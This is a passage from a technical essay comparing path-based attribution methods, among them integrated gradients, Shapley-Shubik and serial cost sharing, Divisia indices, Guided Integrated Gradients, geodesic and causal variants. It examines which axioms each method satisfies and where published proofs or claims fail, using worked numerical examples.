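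The theorem also depends on the restriction to a single path, because the average over all orders satisfies both axioms too. For multilinear functions the restriction makes no difference, because Sun and Sundararajan's axioms allow only one way to divide the change. For other functions, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it on the grounds that averaging over all orders takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. That is a good practical reason to prefer the straight line, but it does not show that the straight line divides the change more fairly.

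### Logarithms and the choice of a zero point

Montgomery's division of a product comes from the geometric path, on which every variable grows at a constant percentage rate:

$$\gamma_i(t) = r_i \left(\frac{s_i}{r_i}\right)^t.$$

The velocity of $x_i$ is $\gamma_i(t)\ln(s_i/r_i)$. If $f$ is a product of the variables, multiplying its partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ by $x_i$ gives $f$ again, so

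$$z_i = \ln\frac{s_i}{r_i} \int_0^1 f(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

The integral is the same for every variable, so the contributions are proportional to the changes in the variables' logarithms. In the import example, spending averages 27.62 along this path. The logarithms of the quantity, the price and the exchange rate rise by 0.223, 2.485 and 0.405. Multiplying each rise by the average spending gives the same contributions as Montgomery's formula.

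Energy analysts call this method the logarithmic mean Divisia index and use it to divide changes in energy use or carbon emissions among factors such as population, income and fuel mix.

The geometric path preserves symmetry, because two variables with the same endpoints grow together. It fails affine scale invariance only because a change of zero point alters the path. Take the index of melting ice again, the number of days times the temperature in degrees Celsius, and let the days go from 1 to 2 and the temperature from 1 to 21 °C. The index rises by 41, and temperature's contribution depends on the thermometer:

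| Scale | Temperature | Geometric path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 1 → 21 | 33.40 | 30 |
| Fahrenheit | 33.8 → 69.8 | 30.05 | 30 |
| Kelvin | 274.15 → 294.15 | 28.97 | 30 |

If the temperature had started at 0 °C, the path would not exist on the Celsius scale, because nothing can grow from zero at a constant percentage rate. An all-black baseline causes the same problem. Replacing the zeros with tiny numbers does not help much, because the division can depend on which numbers we choose. For example, if both factors of $x_1x_2$ should go from 0 to 1, but we start $x_1$ at 0.001 and $x_2$ at 0.000001 instead, then $x_2$ gets twice as much of the change as $x_1$.

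A zero point is meaningful when it marks the absence of the quantity, because ratios then compare actual amounts. A price of 12 is twelve times a price of 1 in any currency, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

For prices and quantities, an analyst can therefore drop the requirement about zero points, but infinitely many paths then remain. We can make the path straight in the variables themselves, in their square roots, in their logarithms, or in any other power. All these paths preserve symmetry and survive a change of units, but they divide the rise in spending differently:

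| The path is straight in the | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values themselves | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| Square roots | 7.43 | 65.32 | 13.25 |
| Logarithms | 6.16 | 68.64 | 11.20 |

One can also argue that affine scale invariance is too weak. According to Koster, Yves Sprumont argued in 1997 that shares should not depend on the conventions for measuring demand, so they should stay the same under any re-measurement that preserves the order of values. Shapley-Shubik meets this requirement, but the straight-line method does not. For example, a sound engineer can record intensity directly or in decibels, which are logarithmic. A straight path in decibels is a geometric path in intensity, so the straight-line method can give different shares on the two scales.

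So affine scale invariance excludes the geometric path but allows the straight line. It suits variables for which equal steps mean equal amounts but the zero point is set by convention, such as dates and Celsius temperatures. For other variables, an analyst needs some other reason to choose the scale on which the path is straight.

### Proportional shares

The other three theorems do not assume a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires the contributions to be proportional to the variables' final values when the function depends only on their sum and they all start at zero. For example, if two departments order 9 and 16 boxes from a supplier who charges the square root of the total number, the bill is 5. Proportionality requires the same price per box, so the departments pay 1.80 and 3.20. Under Shapley-Shubik, they would pay 2 and 3, and under the serial method, about 2.12 and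 2.88.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the straight-line path gives the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Sundararajan and Najmi had stated a similar result without non-decreasing positivity. Both results rely on a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Moulin, but a short calculation shows why a condition on sums can determine how to divide changes in other functions.

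By affine scale invariance, proportionality extends to weighted sums. If we measure $x_1$ in units half as large, for example, $2x_1 + x_2$ becomes a plain sum. We can then write other polynomials in terms of powers of weighted sums:

$$6x_1^2x_2 = (2x_1 + x_2)^3 - 2(x_1 + x_2)^3 - 6x_1^3 + x_2^3.$$

Write $6x_1^2x_2$ as $(2x_1 + x_2)^3 - 2(x_1 + x_2)^3 - 6x_1^3 + x_2^3$, and let both variables go from 0 to 1. The first cube rises by 27, and $x_1$ gets two thirds of this, or 18. The second rises by 8, and $x_1$ gets half, or 4, which the coefficient doubles to 8. The term $6x_1^3$ is credited entirely to $x_1$, and $x_2^3$ to $x_2$. By linearity, $x_1$ gets 18 − 8 − 6 = 4 of the total of 6. Its share of $x_1^2x_2$ is therefore ⅔, as on the straight line. The same approach works for every polynomial, and non-decreasing positivity extends the result to functions that polynomials can approximate.

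Proportionality and affine scale invariance are most convincing in different situations. Proportionality makes sense for variables of the same kind, such as boxes or dollars, but these usually share a unit, so there is little reason to rescale them separately. A price and a temperature can sensibly be rescaled separately, but adding them is meaningless, so proportionality is less convincing for them. Both axioms are reasonable when investors pay into one fund in different currencies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that proportionality seems more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning.

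Even for variables of the same kind, proportional shares may seem unfair. Suppose two people share a server whose cost is the square of its total use. If each uses one unit, the cost is 4 and each pays 2. If the second person's use rises to 9 units, the cost becomes 100, and the first person pays 10 for the same one unit. The serial method still charges the first person 2. According to Koster, the most essential feature of serial cost sharing is that it protects small users from the excessive demands of large ones.

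Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, show that this conflict cannot be avoided by a cleverer method. They start from additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom, and consider four further requirements:

- scale invariance
- demand monotonicity, so that a higher demand never lowers one's own share
- average-cost pricing for goods of the same kind, which corresponds to proportionality
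- an upper limit on each share for goods of the same kind

Scale invariance and average-cost pricing together single out the straight-line path, while demand monotonicity and the upper limit single out the serial method. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity give the random order methods. No method satisfies any other pair of these four axioms, so a firm that wants the proportional shares of average-cost pricing has to accept that a user's share may sometimes fall as that user's demand rises.

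### Comparing the effects of different variables

Another theorem uses symmetric monotonicity, which concerns a variable's contribution per unit of its own change. If $\partial f/\partial x_i \le \partial g/\partial x_j$ everywhere in the box between $r$ and $s$, then the per-unit contribution of $x_i$ to the change in $f$ must not exceed that of $x_j$ to the change in $g$. The contribution of a variable that does not change must be zero.

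The condition excludes other methods only because it compares different variables. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the same variable, every average of monotone path methods satisfies it, because the contribution per unit is then an average of the partial derivative with non-negative weights. When the variables differ, the condition implies proportionality. In a function of $x_1 + x_2$, the two partial derivatives are always equal, so the two variables must get the same amount per unit.

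We can use the axiom to divide $x_1^2x_2$ in two steps, again with both variables going from 0 to 1. First, the derivative of $x_1x_2^2$ with respect to $x_1$ and the derivative of $x_2^3/3$ with respect to $x_2$ both equal $x_2^2$. Since $x_2$ gets all of the ⅓ from $x_2^3/3$, $x_1$ must get ⅓ from $x_1x_2^2$, which leaves ⅔ for $x_2$. Next, the derivative of $x_1x_2^2$ with respect to $x_2$ and the derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ both equal $2x_1x_2$, so $x_1$ must get ⅔ from $x_1^2x_2$.

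Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof moves powers from one variable to another in this way until only one variable is left. Symmetric monotonicity, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom then together determine the contributions for every polynomial, and approximation extends the result to all real-analytic functions. Extending it to ReLU networks requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a version of symmetric monotonicity with small differences in place of derivatives. Their proof follows one that H. P. Young published for cost sharing in 1985.

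This theorem does not assume affine scale invariance, but whether one more unit of material has a greater effect than one more unit of price still depends on the sizes of the two units. If the firm quotes the price in cents, the derivative with respect to price becomes a hundred times smaller, and the comparison may reverse. The straight line satisfies the axiom in any units, but it is hard to see why this comparison should constrain a method unless the variables have a common unit.

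### Dividing a product by its exponents

The last of the theorems starts from the contributions to simple products. Measure each variable from its starting value, and take a product in which $x_i$ has the exponent $m_i$. On the straight line, every factor has completed the same fraction $t$ of its change, so the integrand for $x_i$ is $m_i t^{m_1 + \dots + m_n - 1}$ times the whole change in the product. Integrating from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives $x_i$ the share

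$$\frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n}.$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take this rule as an axiom. In their example, the function is $(x_1 - r_1)^{100}(x_2 - r_2)$, and it increases from 0 to $2^{101}$ as both variables rise by 2. The straight-line path attributes $100/101$ of this increase to $x_1$ and $1/101$ to $x_2$, while Shapley-Shubik attributes half to each. They call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function.

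One reason to agree with them is that the function is far more sensitive to $x_1$. A 1% larger rise in $x_1$ would have made the final product about 170% higher, while a 1% larger rise in $x_2$ would have added only 1%. But the two variables are equally necessary in the sense that the product would be zero if either had stayed at its starting value. The exponents also depend on how we measure the variables, as with the cylinder's radius and area.

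This theorem is a weaker argument for the straight line than the others, because its main axiom already states the method's answer for every product. Linearity extends that answer to sums of products, and a continuity condition extends it to functions that we can approximate by Taylor polynomials, which match a function's derivatives at the starting point. The condition requires the contributions to these polynomials to approach the contributions to the function itself.

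Lundstrom and Razaviyayn apply this condition to all real-analytic functions, which is too broad. The sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, common in neural networks, is real-analytic, but its Taylor series at 0 diverges when $x$ is greater than $\pi$. If $x$ goes from 0 to 4, its contributions to the successive Taylor polynomials do not converge, so even the straight-line method violates the condition. The theorem holds for functions whose Taylor series, and those of their derivatives, converge throughout the box.

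### What the theorems assume

The four theorems use different combinations of axioms:

| Axiom | Single path | Proportional shares | Symmetric monotonicity | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Dummy | Yes | | Yes | |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | Yes | For ReLU networks | |
| Only one path | Yes | | | |
| Symmetry preservation | Yes | | | |
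| Affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes | | |
| Proportionality | | Yes | | |
| Symmetric monotonicity | | | Yes | |
| Division by exponents | | | | Yes |
| Continuity for Taylor polynomials | | | | Yes |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey, argues that the case for the straight-line path is stronger because several lists of axioms single it out. These lists give a user several possible reasons to choose the path, but the reasons are not independent, since symmetric monotonicity includes proportionality. Shapley-Shubik also has a uniqueness theorem, so such a theorem does not by itself favour either method.

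The survey still relies on the 2017 claim, stating that sensitivity, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation single out the straight line within the classes of methods that the original papers cover. But the serial path, which is also a single monotone path, satisfies all five axioms. None of the survey's seventeen axioms concerns units or zero points, so they cannot exclude the serial path. The survey cites Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper only for further characterisations. It also says that every characterisation fixes the path in advance, but the theorems on proportional shares and symmetric monotonicity do not.

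### Changing coordinates inside a network

Some researchers who study the hidden layers of neural networks have another argument for the straight line. They treat the values of a layer's units as coordinates of a point, and argue that other coordinates, such as sums and differences of those values, could describe the point equally well. We can then choose coordinates so that only one changes between $r$ and $s$. That coordinate should get the whole change in the output, and the others zero.

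Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, and let $u = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $v = x_2 - x_1$. Then $u$ goes from 0 to 1, while $v$ starts and ends at 0. On the straight-line path $v$ stays at 0, so its contribution to the change in any function is 0. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ second, $v$ falls to −1 and returns to 0. For the function $uv$, the contributions along this path are ½ for $v$ and −½ for $u$, although $v$ has not changed overall.

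The argument works if the route must stay the same when the coordinates change. A route that is monotone in every set of coordinates must be straight, because we can always choose coordinates in which the endpoints differ in only one. Without that condition, the argument does not exclude other methods. For example, Shapley-Shubik applied directly to $u$ and $v$ switches only $u$ and gives $v$ zero, as required. Every monotone path method passes this test if we choose its route after choosing the coordinates.

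Some coordinates are also better than others. In the import example, management wants to know the contribution of the price and has no use for that of the price plus the quantity. Even inside a network, a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the units a special role that their sums and differences lack.

The straight-line contributions also depend on the choice of coordinates. In the original variables, $uv$ equals $(x_2^2 - x_1^2)/2$, so $x_1$ contributes −½ and $x_2$ contributes ½, which cancel. In the new coordinates, $u$ and $v$ both contribute zero.

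## Paths taken from recorded history, from the function or from data

A user may choose a path because the variables followed a known route between the two settings, because the function behaves erratically along the straight line, or because some inputs cause others. Paths chosen for these reasons often violate axioms that the straight line satisfies.

### The recorded route

If the importing firm kept weekly records, the path its inputs took can be read from them. Suppose the supplier raised the price first, the firm then bought more, and the exchange rate moved last. Along this path, the price contributes 44, the quantity 12 and the exchange rate 30. The straight-line path gives 62.33, 8.58 and 15.08, but it passes through combinations of inputs that never occurred.

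Economists use recorded routes to split the growth of a total value, such as a country's output, into a price part and a quantity part. Let $V = \sum p_i q_i$ be the value of all goods, and let $w_i = p_i q_i / V$ be the share of good $i$. At any moment,

$$\frac{d \ln V}{dt} = \sum_i w_i \frac{d \ln p_i}{dt} + \sum_i w_i \frac{d \ln q_i}{dt}.$$

Integrating the first sum over time gives the logarithm of the Divisia price index, and integrating the second gives that of the Divisia quantity index. This is a path method applied to $\ln V$, with the contributions of the prices grouped in one index and those of the quantities in the other. By completeness, the product of the two indices is the ratio of the final value to the starting value.

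*The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity* (Oulton, 2022) describes Divisia indices as the ideal that official statistics should approximate. One advantage is that statisticians can compute separate indices for manufacturing and services, combine them, and get the same result as if they had treated all industries together.

The disadvantage is path dependence, which Oulton traces in the economics literature to a 1973 article by Charles Hulten. Two countries could have identical prices and quantities in 2000 and again in 2020 and still have different Divisia inflation over the period. The price index depends only on the endpoints if buyers' spending shares depend only on prices, not on income, because the shares are then the slopes of a single function, the logarithm of the cost of one unit of living standard. But Oulton finds this assumption unattractive, because the share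 households spend on food falls as they get richer.

Prices and quantities can also return to where they started. Suppose a shop sells 10 boxes of detergent a week at a price of 2, then holds a sale, and its customers react with a delay:

| Step | Change in weekly revenue | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls from 2 to 1 | −10 | Price |
| Sales rise from 10 to 30 boxes | +20 | Quantity |
| Price returns to 2 | +30 | Price |
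| Sales return to 10 boxes | −40 | Quantity |

Revenue, price and quantity all end where they began, but price contributes 20 and quantity contributes −20. By the area formula, 20 is the area the route encloses. Official price indices that chain many short comparisons have a related problem, chain drift, in which the index does not return to its starting level when prices do. The IMF's *Chain drift problem and multilateral indices* attributes this drift mostly to temporary discounts.

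A recorded route does not depend on the function, so completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom still hold. Affine scale invariance also holds, because converting the records to another unit converts the route too. But if a variable reverses direction, the sign axioms and sensitivity(a) can fail, as they did for the route through the brake. Symmetry preservation can fail even without reversals, because two interchangeable variables with the same endpoints may have moved at different times.

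### When nobody recorded the route

Records usually cover only some dates, so analysts have to fill in the path between them. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, finds that every index comparing two periods is a line integral along some path. An economist who uses only the first and last prices and quantities has therefore still assumed a path, perhaps without knowing which one.

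Demographers want to know how much the death rate at each age from each cause contributed to a change in life expectancy, which is a known function of those rates. *A decomposition method based on a model of continuous change* (2008), by Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher, explicitly assumes that the variables change continuously along an "actual or hypothetical dimension" and integrates each partial derivative along that path. It presents this model as a justification for having no interaction terms. However, the assumed path divides the interaction among the variables rather than removing it, and another path would divide it differently.

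Later studies make similar assumptions about the path between observations. *Contributions of injury deaths to changes in life expectancy and disparity* compares two periods in each of the G7 countries and assumes that the rates changed continuously and proportionally. In ecology, *Temporal resolution of birth rate analysis in zooplankton* divides changes in a birth rate among fecundity and two other factors, and assumes that all three changed linearly between sampling dates. This path follows the real history closely when samples are frequent, and reduces to the straight-line method when there are only two.

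*Evaluation of age-specific causes of death* applies the demographers' method to Italy from 1960 to 2015, and gives 2000 and 2015 as example dates to compare. The straight line is a fair guess at the path between those dates if many death rates fell steadily, but a poor one if one cause of death surged and then receded. Yearly death rates would show such a surge.

Recorded history can also help to compare two countries on the same date. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* splits the gap in length of life between the United States and England and Wales into a part that already existed at an earlier date and a part that arose from later trends. Its contour method follows a path back in time through one country's death rates, across to the other country's rates at the earlier date, and forward again to the present. A straight line between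 the two countries' present rates cannot separate these two parts because it does not include their earlier rates.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

An input to a neural network usually has no history that could define a path. A photograph, for example, is not made by gradually brightening a black image. Some researchers therefore use the network itself to determine the path.

In photographs, the straight-line path often assigns sizeable contributions to scattered background pixels. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, attribute part of this noise to the path. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the line, but the partial derivatives remained large. The pixels' effects on the output nearly cancelled at each step, but individual pixels could still accumulate contributions.

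The method starts at the baseline and computes every pixel's partial derivative. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it takes the 10% with the smallest derivatives in absolute value and moves only these a little towards their final values. It then recomputes the derivatives and repeats until every pixel has reached its final value. A user can keep the path closer to the straight line from the baseline to the input by adding "anchors", points on that line that the path must pass through.

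No pixel moves backwards along the path, so the method satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom, sensitivity(a) and both sign axioms. It also satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradient. Kapishnikov and colleagues repeat the 2017 mistake of inferring sensitivity(a) from completeness alone, but their conclusion is correct because the path is monotone.

They leave additivity for further study, and it fails. To see this, we can use a simple version of their rule, which first moves the variable with the smaller derivative at the start. Let both variables go from 0 to 1:

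| Function | Moves first | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1$ | $x_2$ | 1.1 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2 + 0.2x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total of the two rows above | | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| $2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The last function is the sum of the first two, so an additive method would give it the contributions in the third row. If a prediction is the average of two networks' outputs, the explanation of that prediction can therefore be very different from the average of the two networks' separate explanations.

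A better rule for choosing the path would not avoid this problem. By the repaired theorem, any method that satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity gives the same contributions as a fixed average of monotone paths. Adapting the path to the function therefore helps only if the method violates at least one of these axioms.

Affine scale invariance also fails, because a derivative depends on the unit of the input. If the importing firm quotes its price in cents, the price has the smallest derivative, moves first and contributes 44. If it uses tens of currency units, the price moves last and contributes 82.5. These are the price's lowest and highest possible contributions along any monotone path. Pixels share a unit, so the failure matters less for photographs than for a table of ages, incomes and temperatures.

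Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that their method preserves symmetry, since interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal derivatives and move together. But a slight difference in their values can make their contributions very different. Take $x_1x_2$ with starting values of 0 and final values of 1 and 1.01. Both variables start to move, $x_2$ slightly faster. From then on, the derivative with respect to $x_2$, which equals $x_1$, is the smaller of the two, so $x_2$ completes its move while $x_1$ is still close to 0. As a result, $x_1$ gets almost all of the total change of 1.01, and $x_2$ gets almost none. With final values of 1.01 and 1, the contributions swap. The straight-line path gives each variable half in both cases.

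### How Guided Integrated Gradients performed in tests

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the contributions with regions that people had marked in the images. Their score is 1 if every pixel inside the region ranks above every pixel outside it, and about 0.5 for a random ranking. They used roughly 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from Open Images and 165 retina scans, with a black baseline:

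| Method | ImageNet, three networks | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610–0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Straight line | 0.629–0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.705–0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.691–0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The guided path clearly does better on photographs, but on the retina scans it scores far below the straight line without the anchors. The edge detector beats the straight line on Open Images, even though it only marks places where neighboring pixels differ and doesn't use the network. A high score therefore shows that a method finds the object, but doesn't show what the network used.

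Another of their tests shows the network only the regions that a method ranks highest and measures how soon the network recognizes the image. The guided path with 20 anchors scored between 0.453 and 0.584 on the three ImageNet networks, and the straight line scored between 0.402 and 0.544. Grad-CAM, which isn't a path method and uses the network's internal layers to highlight coarse regions, scored between 0.691 and 0.763.

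They also ran a test that needs no annotations. They went from an image to one random point, then to a second, then back to the image, and added up each pixel's contributions over the three legs. They argue that each pixel's correct total is zero, because every closed route has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 such routes, the guided method's mean squared error was between about a fifth and a quarter of the straight line's for two networks, and a little over a quarter for the third.

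This test is a poor way to judge a method. Subtracting one cost-sharing answer from another always passes, because each point has fixed shares and the differences around any loop cancel. Yet in the import example it gave the quantity and the price equal credit, although their changes were very different. A good path method can fail the test whenever the inputs interact inside the triangle.

### The geodesic method

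*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* also avoids steep regions, but it considers the whole path at once. It defines a path's length as the total amount the output rises and falls along it, and looks for a geodesic, meaning a shortest path.

This definition alone excludes very little. Every path on which the output never reverses has the same length, $|f(s) - f(r)|$, and no path is shorter. All monotone paths for $x_1x_2$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are therefore geodesics, even though they divide the product between the two inputs in every possible proportion.

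The paper's programs use a more selective criterion, which multiplies the distance travelled by the size of the gradient. For problems with few variables, the program takes several thousand sample points and links each one to its nearest neighbors. It weights each link by its length times the typical size of the gradient along it, then finds the chain of links from $r$ to $s$ with the smallest total weight. Images have too many variables for this, so another program starts from the straight line and shifts the intermediate points away from large gradients, with a penalty for straying too far.

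The paper also proposes a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires

$$|z_1| + \dots + |z_n| = |f(s) - f(r)|,$$

and states that a path satisfies it exactly when the path is a geodesic. A simple counterexample is profit, $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is revenue and $x_2$ is cost. If both rise from 0 to 1, profit does not change, so the axiom requires both contributions to be zero. But every path gives 1 to revenue and −1 to cost, as does every other method that satisfies additivity, completeness and the dummy axiom. The published proof assumes that a geodesic always moves in the direction of the gradient. For this function, that direction is $(1, -1)$, and a route that keeps to it never reaches $(1, 1)$.

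The axiom is meant to rule out large contributions of opposite sign that arise only from a poorly chosen path. It also rules out real offsetting contributions, like the ones here.

The geodesic method does not keep linearity, because its path depends on the function, although the paper says it keeps all the axioms of integrated gradients. Sensitivity(a) is also in doubt because the path can reverse, and one of the method's claimed advantages relies on such reversals. The paper's opening example is a photograph of black jets, explained with a black baseline. Every monotone path assigns zero to the black pixels, so the geodesic method can credit them only if its path brightens them and then darkens them again.

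The paper reports two experiments. In the first, a small network separates two interlocking crescents of points. The test ranks the points by the total size of their contributions and checks how many of the top half the network assigns to the upper crescent. The score adds up the results over several noise levels, so the maximum is 0.6. In the second, the researchers blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in 100 photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell, both as a probability and in log-odds:

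| Method | Crescents | Probability | Log-odds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | |
| Guided | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| Straight line | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 30 |
| Geodesic, linked points | 0.531 | | | |
| Geodesic, shifted line | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 840 |

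Higher is better in the three score columns. The geodesic method scores highest in all three, but the crescent test measures nearly the same thing as the new axiom, so it favors a method designed around that axiom. The photograph results are more persuasive, though they come from one network and have no confidence intervals. The paper reports a 15% gain in log-odds over the runner-up, but an increase from 1.28 to 1.44 is 12.5%.

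Guided Integrated Gradients scores below the straight line on all three measures here, although it beat the straight line on photographs in its own paper. Researchers also disagree about which way a path should bend. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes another method, IG², whose path is directed through steep gradients to avoid flat regions where the output no longer changes.

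### Keeping the path but changing the weights

In some methods, the function affects the division but not the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general scheme that divides each small change in the output along the path among the inputs, using weights that depend on the gradient. The weights sum to 1, so completeness holds. One existing method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, makes the weights proportional to the squares of the partial derivatives.

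Squaring the derivatives gives wrong attributions even for a linear function. Let $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1. The squared derivatives are 1 and 4, so $x_1$ gets a fifth of the total change of 3, or 0.6, and $x_2$ gets 2.4. Linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom require 1 and 2. Even if $x_2$ stays at 0, it gets 0.8 of the total change of 1.

### Paths that follow the data

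A path can follow the network's training data instead of adapting to the function. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* describes Manifold Integrated Gradients, whose path passes through images that are realistic according to a generative model. All classifiers trained on the same data can share this path, so linearity holds across them. But a pixel may brighten and then darken along the path, so the sign axioms and sensitivity(a) can fail. The user must also retrain the classifier on the generative model's reconstructions, so the method explains the retrained classifier instead of the original.

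*Causal Integrated Gradients* uses the data in another way. Its intermediate points stay on the straight line, but it moves credit from effects to their causes. The user supplies a graph that shows which inputs cause which, and an auxiliary model learns to predict each input from its direct causes. Suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and that the auxiliary model predicts $x_2$ to be $c(x_1)$. The contributions are then

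$$z_1 = \int_0^1 \left( \partial_1 f + c'(x_1)\,\partial_2 f \right) \frac{dx_1}{dt}\,dt, \qquad z_2 = \int_0^1 \partial_2 f \left( \frac{dx_2}{dt} - c'(x_1)\frac{dx_1}{dt} \right) dt.$$

The cause gets credit for the movement in $x_2$ that it predicts, and the rest is credited to $x_2$. Suppose the output of the flood model that ignores its rainfall input is just the river level in metres. If the rainfall predicts a rise of 2 metres and the river rises by 3, rainfall gets 2 and the river level gets 1.

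The method violates the dummy axiom by design, since rainfall gets credit although the model does not use it. It also violates non-decreasing positivity. If the river rises by only 1 metre, rainfall still gets 2 and the river gets −1, although a higher river never lowers the output.

Completeness holds for any graph. Linearity and implementation invariance hold as long as the graph and the auxiliary model stay the same for all the functions being compared. Symmetry preservation holds only if two interchangeable inputs also have the same causes and effects, with the same relations to them.

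*Causal Integrated Gradients* proves sensitivity(a) only for an input's direct part, and the full contribution can violate it. Take $f = x_1 - x_2$, and suppose that a rise in $x_1$ normally causes an equal rise in $x_2$. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0, the output rises by 1. The direct part of $x_1$ is 1, but $x_1$ also gets −1 for the rise it would normally cause in $x_2$, so its full contribution is 0. The whole increase is attributed to $x_2$ because it did not rise as expected.

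In artificial problems with 100 to 1,000 inputs, the method's rankings of the inputs that have no causes of their own matched the true causal effects almost perfectly. Rankings from the straight-line path were considerably less accurate. In simulated gene data, the method was the best of those tested at identifying the genes that drove the simulation.

The researchers then used real blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein. The causal method ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than the straight line did. But only 34–52% of its ten top-ranked genes (depending on the type of cell) had clearly changed in activity, compared with 94–100% for the straight line. The paper explains that regulators seldom change much themselves, so the causal method may be good at finding regulators and the straight line at finding genes whose activity changed.

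The results also depend on the graph. In the paper's tests, missing or reversed links harmed the results, but spurious links did little harm. A common cause that the graph omits can also distort the contributions. The paper says the method is not meant for debugging a model. A user who wants to know whether a flood model uses its rainfall input should choose a method that satisfies the dummy axiom.

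### Averaging over many starting points

A user who cannot justify any single starting point can average over many. Expected gradients, a common version for neural networks, draws starting values from a data set and averages the straight-line contributions. Completeness then becomes

$$z_1 + \dots + z_n = f(s) - \text{average of } f(r),$$

so the contributions explain how the output differs from the average starting output. Linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance survive if the collection of starting points is the same for every function.

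However, averaging over starting values can give zero to a variable that affects the function. Let $f = x_1$, with a final value of 0.5 and equally likely starting values of 0 and 1. The two contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, so their average is zero. With only a black baseline, black pixels always get zero. Averaging over a black and a white baseline fixes this, but for a linear function, medium-gray pixels then get zero.

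Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this for the straight line. Replacing the black baseline with two random ones raised the score from 0.655 to 0.689 on one ImageNet network and from 0.557 to 0.600 on Open Images, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retina scans. The gains on ImageNet and Open Images were more than half as large as those the guided path achieved with a black baseline.

The starting points can also lie on the straight line itself. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that averaging over such points is equivalent to weighting the derivatives along the original line. A point a fraction $t$ of the way along counts only for the starting points behind it, so its weight is the probability $G(t)$ that a random starting point lies there:

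$$z_i = (s_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f(r + t(s - r))\,G(t)\,dt.$$

If the starting points are spread evenly along the line, $G(t) = t$, so later points count more than earlier ones. In the import example, this attributes 5.71 to the quantity, 34.38 to the price and 9.88 to the exchange rate. The total is 49.96 instead of 86 because the method now divides the difference between 90 and the average spending along the line, which is 40.04.

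In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) want starting points at which the network's output is almost the same as at the input but every pixel differs by at least some minimum amount. Ideally, the starting point and the input also lie in a region where the network is linear and all paths within the region therefore give the same contributions. But by completeness these contributions sum to almost zero, so they no longer explain why the output is high. They instead describe how the network responds near the input, much as the gradient does.

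*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the moving point with a moving probability distribution. As the distribution moves, the method integrates the changes in the model's average output over it. This avoids relying on the output at any single intermediate input, but the contributions divide a change in an average, and the user must choose the distributions.

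### Can tests on neural networks settle the choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms in 2017 partly because they distrusted tests that alter the input. Suppose we black out the pixels that a method ranks highest, and the network's confidence hardly falls. The method may have chosen the wrong pixels, or the network may be responding strangely because the altered picture is unlike anything in its training data.

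The geodesic paper's figures support this concern. Blacking out pixels at random scored 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the straight line and 0.27 for the geodesic method. More than half of the best score therefore comes from damaging the picture, regardless of which pixels are blacked out.

The objection is weaker when researchers compare several methods on the same network and images, because the network's oddities then affect every method. The gap between 0.21 and 0.27 is therefore hard to dismiss as an effect of the network alone. But the methods damage the pictures differently. One may remove a solid patch and another scattered dots, and a network can be much more sensitive to one kind of damage than the other, whichever pixels it used in the original picture.

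Evaluating a method against human annotations avoids altering the input, but requires assuming that the network uses the same parts of an image as people do. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a method that correctly reports this would get a low score.

Functions with a known formula provide a cleaner test. For an additively separable function, the basic axioms determine each input's contribution, so the squared weights fail on $x_1 + 2x_2$ even if they do well on photographs. But all fixed path methods pass this test, and for functions with interactions there is no agreed answer to test them against.

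## What a contribution says about responsibility
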